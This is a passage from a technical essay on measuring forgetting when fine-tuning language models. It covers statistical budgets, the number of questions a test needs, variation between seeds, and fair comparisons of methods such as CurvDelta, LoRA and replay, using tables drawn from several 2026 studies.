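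Whether a correction for multiple tests is necessary depends on the decision. If a developer ships a model only when all eight abilities pass, testing each ability at 5% is enough, because a model with one unacceptable loss has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that ability. If the developer tries eight models and ships any that passes, eight bad models would give about a one in three chance of at least one false pass. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer has to test each model at 0.6%. The same correction is needed if the developer goes down a list of runs after the first choice fails its final test.

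Shapiro also applied a 3 pp limit to small tests during training, comparing the measured drop directly with the limit. On a 64-question arithmetic check, one model went from 60 right answers to 58, a drop of 3.1 pp, which stopped the run halfway through a planned comparison. Shapiro acknowledges that a difference of two answers is not statistically meaningful. If a tenth of the answers change with no real loss of ability, about one such check in four exceeds the limit. On a larger check of 256 puzzles worded as ordinary sentences, the score dropped 5.9 pp, exceeding the same limit, after the model had trained on a reversed version of its puzzle.

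Another of Shapiro's comparisons shows why passing on average isn't enough. A version that trained only 6 million weights solved 1,501 of 1,792 puzzles, against 1,506 for a version that trained 180 million, a gap well within 3 percentage points. But Shapiro had also required the smaller version to stay within eight answers of the larger one at each of 14 difficulty levels, and at the three hardest it was 12, 14 and 13 answers behind.

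### How many questions a budget needs

To have an 80% chance of passing a model whose true drop is d, at a budget of ε, the developer needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · f / (ε − d)²

questions. The factor 0.842 corresponds to the 80%. If a tenth of the answers change and the model has lost nothing, showing that the drop is below 1 pp takes 6.18 · 0.1 / 0.01², or about 6,200 questions.

| True drop | Budget | Questions needed |
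|---|---|---|
| 0 pp | 3 pp | 690 |
| 0 pp | 2 pp | 1,500 |
| 1 pp | 2 pp | 6,200 |
| 0 pp | 1 pp | 6,200 |
| 0.5 pp | 1 pp | 24,700 |

The numbers double if a fifth of the answers change. A developer can estimate f from the validation questions before deciding how large the final test has to be.

By this formula, the tests in Joshi and colleagues' suite support very different caps. If a tenth of the answers change and there is no real loss, the 13,539 MMLU questions are enough to check a cap of 0.7 pp, the 4,500 mathematics questions a cap of 1.2 pp, the 467 questions on common falsehoods a cap of 3.6 pp, and the 271 instruction-following prompts a cap of only 4.8 pp. Instruction following, which the suite measures least precisely, fell most in their chemistry and bar-exam runs.

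The average over all nine abilities has a standard error of about 0.37 pp, which is small enough to check a budget of 0.9 pp. Instruction following contributes a third of the variance. Because the average weights every ability equally, a thousand more instruction-following prompts would reduce the standard error far more than ten thousand more MMLU questions.

Even a test with hundreds of questions can be inconclusive. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed code models with better-preserved versions on 542 programming tasks, with a margin of 3 points, or about 16 tasks. At two of the four model sizes, the corrected p-value was 0.051, just too high to pass.

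These calculations apply to one finished model, but a claim that a recipe stays within budget also has to account for variation between seeds. The SFT recipe that Joshi and colleagues chose for chemistry lost 1.4 pp on average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.27 pp. With only three runs, the factor 1.645 has to rise to 2.92, which gives an upper limit of 1.9 pp, just within a budget of 2 pp. The tool-use recipe lost 2.8 pp on average, which is within a budget of 3 pp, but its upper limit is 3.4 pp, so three runs aren't enough to show that the recipe stays within that budget.

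### How comparisons between methods mislead

Comparing methods is harder still, because each method's results depend on its settings and vary by chance between training runs. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* reviews 64 papers that introduced or tested ways to fine-tune with few trainable weights. Nearly all used the same starting model and data for the methods they compared. Only nine documented training both the new method and its main competitor more than once and reported the resulting variation. Only seven documented choosing each method's learning rate from at least three candidates using separate validation data. Most of the rest were unclear on these points, so some may have included these checks without reporting them.

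With one run per method, you can't tell a better method from a luckier seed, and even three runs may not be enough. At a budget of 2 pp, Joshi and colleagues' SFT runs gained 3.4 pp more on chemistry than self-distillation did. That lead is 2.7 times its standard error, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold with three runs per method. At a budget of 3 pp, the two methods look tied on chemistry, but the data only rule out SFT being more than about 4 pp worse. Because SFT uses less compute, a limit on how much worse it could be may be more useful to a developer than a test of which method is better. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* credits a method with an efficiency gain if it uses less of some resource and its result is non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin.

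Choosing each method's settings only by its score on the new skill also distorts a comparison. A method that needs a high learning rate for its last point of gain will seem to cause a lot of forgetting, even if a slightly lower rate would have kept almost all of the gain. Liu and colleagues traced LoRA's reputation for forgetting less to this practice, and the dispute over SFT and on-policy training was largely due to the same mistake.

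Trying fewer settings for a method also puts it at a disadvantage. For example, Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate for all their low-parameter methods, which favoured the methods it suited. Xiao and colleagues tried eight learning rates for CurvDelta and several rivals, but trained LoRA and two of its variants with settings that another team had chosen for its own study. Those settings may be good, but that team hadn't chosen them to preserve old abilities.

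A method may forget little because it has learned little. Continual learning researchers call the failure to learn intransigence. In *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation*, Aguilar, Herbozo Contreras and colleagues (2026) measure it separately from forgetting, by comparison with a reference model that learns the new task well. In Huang and colleagues' medical experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, four supervised methods with few trainable weights stayed within a budget of 3 percentage points.

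| Method | Medical gain (pp) | Drop (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| OFT, blocks of 16 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| KeepLoRA | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| IA³ | −16.3 | −1.3 |
| VeRA | −17.9 | 0.0 |

All four scored lower on medical questions than the model did before training. The right choice is therefore the untouched model, even though ranking the runs by retention would put IA³ first. With reinforcement learning, OFT with blocks of 32 gained 0.4 percentage points and lost nothing, so the task was possible within the budget.

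### Comparing frontiers at the same drop

A fair comparison gives each method the same number of runs, keeps all of them, and asks how much each method gains at a given loss. For method m, the largest gain within a budget of ε is

Gₘ(ε) = max gain(r) over the runs r of method m with drop(r) ≤ ε

A plot of the best result within budget ε rises in a step whenever a larger ε admits a better run. If one method's curve is higher at every budget, that method is better for any developer. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the budget, and the comparison should include budgets on both sides of the crossing.

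Researchers have to choose runs using validation questions and plot the gains and drops measured on test questions. Otherwise the frontier consists of the luckiest runs at each level of drop, and a method's frontier moves outward as it gets more runs, even if the extra runs are no better. Each saved checkpoint also counts as a run.

It also helps to know how close a run is to falling off the frontier. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* measures how much worse a model's energy use would have to be before another model beat it on both energy and accuracy. With a forgetting budget, the equivalent is how much larger a run's drop in old abilities would have to be before it fell off the frontier. If that increase is smaller than the measurement error, the run's place on the frontier could be due to that error.

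### Summary numbers and their hidden weights

Many papers reduce the trade-off to one number, which always contains an exchange rate between new and old abilities. Xiao and colleagues report an "ALL" column beside their separate averages for the new skill and for retention. For mathematics, it is the plain average of five test scores, two for mathematics and three for general knowledge. This weights the average maths score by 0.4 and the average retention score by 0.6, so a 1.5-point gain in maths offsets a one-point drop in retention. The rate comes from the number of tests in each group. With one maths test instead of two, a one-point drop in retention would take a 3-point gain in maths to offset.

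On Llama-2-7B, this exchange rate determines which method ranks first. Replay scores 40.2 in the combined column and CurvLoRA scores 40.1. Replay gains 3.3 pp more and loses 2.2 pp more, so the two would tie if each point lost counted as much as about 1.5 points gained, which is almost exactly the column's rate. With one more retention test of the same average difficulty, CurvLoRA would have come first.

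Averaging a method's gain over a range of budgets makes the result depend less on the choice of a single budget, but it treats every budget in the range as equally likely. A developer who has already chosen a budget needs only the gain at that budget.

### The CurvDelta table at fixed budgets

Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics using CurvDelta, which keeps weight changes in directions that matter little to old behaviour, and its low-rank version, CurvLoRA. Before training, the model averaged 45.6% on the three retention tests and scored zero on both maths tests, so its gain in maths equals its score after training. The zero scores suggest that part of this gain is learning to answer in the form that the grader expects.

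| Method | Gain (pp) | Drop (pp) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurvLoRA | 33.3 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
| Replay | 36.6 | 3.1 | 40.2 |
| MiLoRA | 34.3 | 3.2 | 39.2 |
| OPLoRA | 34.9 | 3.3 | 39.4 |
| CurvDelta | 34.7 | 3.8 | 39.0 |
| CorDA | 30.3 | 5.4 | 36.2 |
| PiSSA | 32.9 | 6.1 | 36.9 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 | 8.7 | 36.6 |
| LoRA | 34.2 | 13.3 | 33.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 36.0 | 13.9 | 33.4 |

Under budgets of 1, 2 and 3 pp, only CurvLoRA qualifies, with a gain of 33.3 pp. Under a budget of 4 pp, five methods qualify, and plain replay has the largest gain, 36.6 pp. This is also the largest gain in the whole table, so no method does better at any larger budget. The frontier therefore consists of CurvLoRA and replay. CurvDelta isn't on it, because replay gains 1.9 pp more and loses 0.7 pp less.

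Reading their other three experiments the same way gives different winners. The table shows the best method at each budget, with its gain in percentage points.

| Model and new skill | 1 pp | 2 pp | 4 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | CurvLoRA, 33.3 | CurvLoRA, 33.3 | Replay, 36.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | None | CurvDelta, 24.6 | CurvDelta, 24.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | CrispEdit, 19.0 | CurvDelta, 21.2 | CurvDelta, 21.2 |
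| Gemma-3-1B, code | CurvDelta, 12.6 | CurvDelta, 12.6 | Full fine-tuning, 12.9 |

CurvDelta has the largest gain and the smallest drop of all the methods for code on Llama-2-7B. On Gemma-3-1B, ordinary fine-tuning is ahead by 0.3 pp with a 4 pp budget, but that difference could easily be noise.

Replay is the least consistent method. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the drop from mathematics training from 13.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but on Gemma-3-1B it raised the drop from 6.1 to 9.8 points. Xiao and colleagues drew the replay text from only 256 examples. Bethune and colleagues found that models forget more when they are trained many times on the same small set of old text, which might explain the Gemma result. The tables give a single figure for each method, with no repeated runs, so random variation between seeds could also account for some of it.

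The tables report retention only on two sets of factual questions and MMLU, but a developer would also need results on instruction following, writing code and refusing harmful requests. A cap on each test would be stricter than a cap on the average. CurvLoRA's average drop on Llama-2-7B is 0.9 pp, but its drop on one of the factual tests is 1.5 pp, so it would fail a cap of 1 pp on each test.

### What a report should contain

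For a reader to apply their own budget to someone else's results, the report needs:

1. the scores of the untouched model and the trained model on the new skill and on each old ability;
2. the budget, any caps on single abilities, and when the developer fixed them;
3. every setting tried for each method, and the rule for choosing among them;
4. the number of questions used for choosing and for reporting, and whether the two sets overlap;
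5. results from several seeds, with their variation;
6. the gain and the drop at several budgets, measured on the test questions;
7. for a model that will go into use, the upper limit of its drop.

None of four main comparisons from 2026 meets the whole list.

| Paper | Runs per setting | Search for each method | Rule for choosing settings | Gain at fixed budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Three seeds | 21 settings for SFT, 42 for self-distillation | Gain minus drop, or gain within a budget | At 2 and 3 pp |
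| Xiao and colleagues | One figure, no seeds given | Eight learning rates for six methods, borrowed settings for three | Not stated | No |
| Huang and colleagues | One | One learning rate for all low-parameter methods | No search | No |
| *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* | Three seeds | Learning rates tuned for each method | New skill only | No |

Joshi and colleagues come closest. They list every setting and, for the runs with the best gain minus drop, give each ability's score before and after training. Their table of gains at 2 and 3 pp leaves out the test-question drops for the runs it covers, so a reader can't confirm that each run stayed within its budget. They also give no upper limits, but their standard deviations are enough to calculate rough ones, as in the tool-use example above.

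*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* avoids the faults found in its survey by using three seeds and tuning each method separately. But it chooses learning rates only for performance on the new skill, which Liu and colleagues showed can make LoRA look better at retention than it is. This weakens its finding that LoRA limits forgetting most consistently, although its plots cover many learning rates, so readers can compare the methods at similar losses.

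*RL's Razor* (2025) meets the most important requirement for a comparison because it compares whole frontiers. The 2026 self-distillation paper by some of the same researchers doesn't, because it reports only the settings with the best new-task score. Prashant and colleagues did better than the 2026 paper by adding an SFT run chosen to limit the drop in existing abilities.
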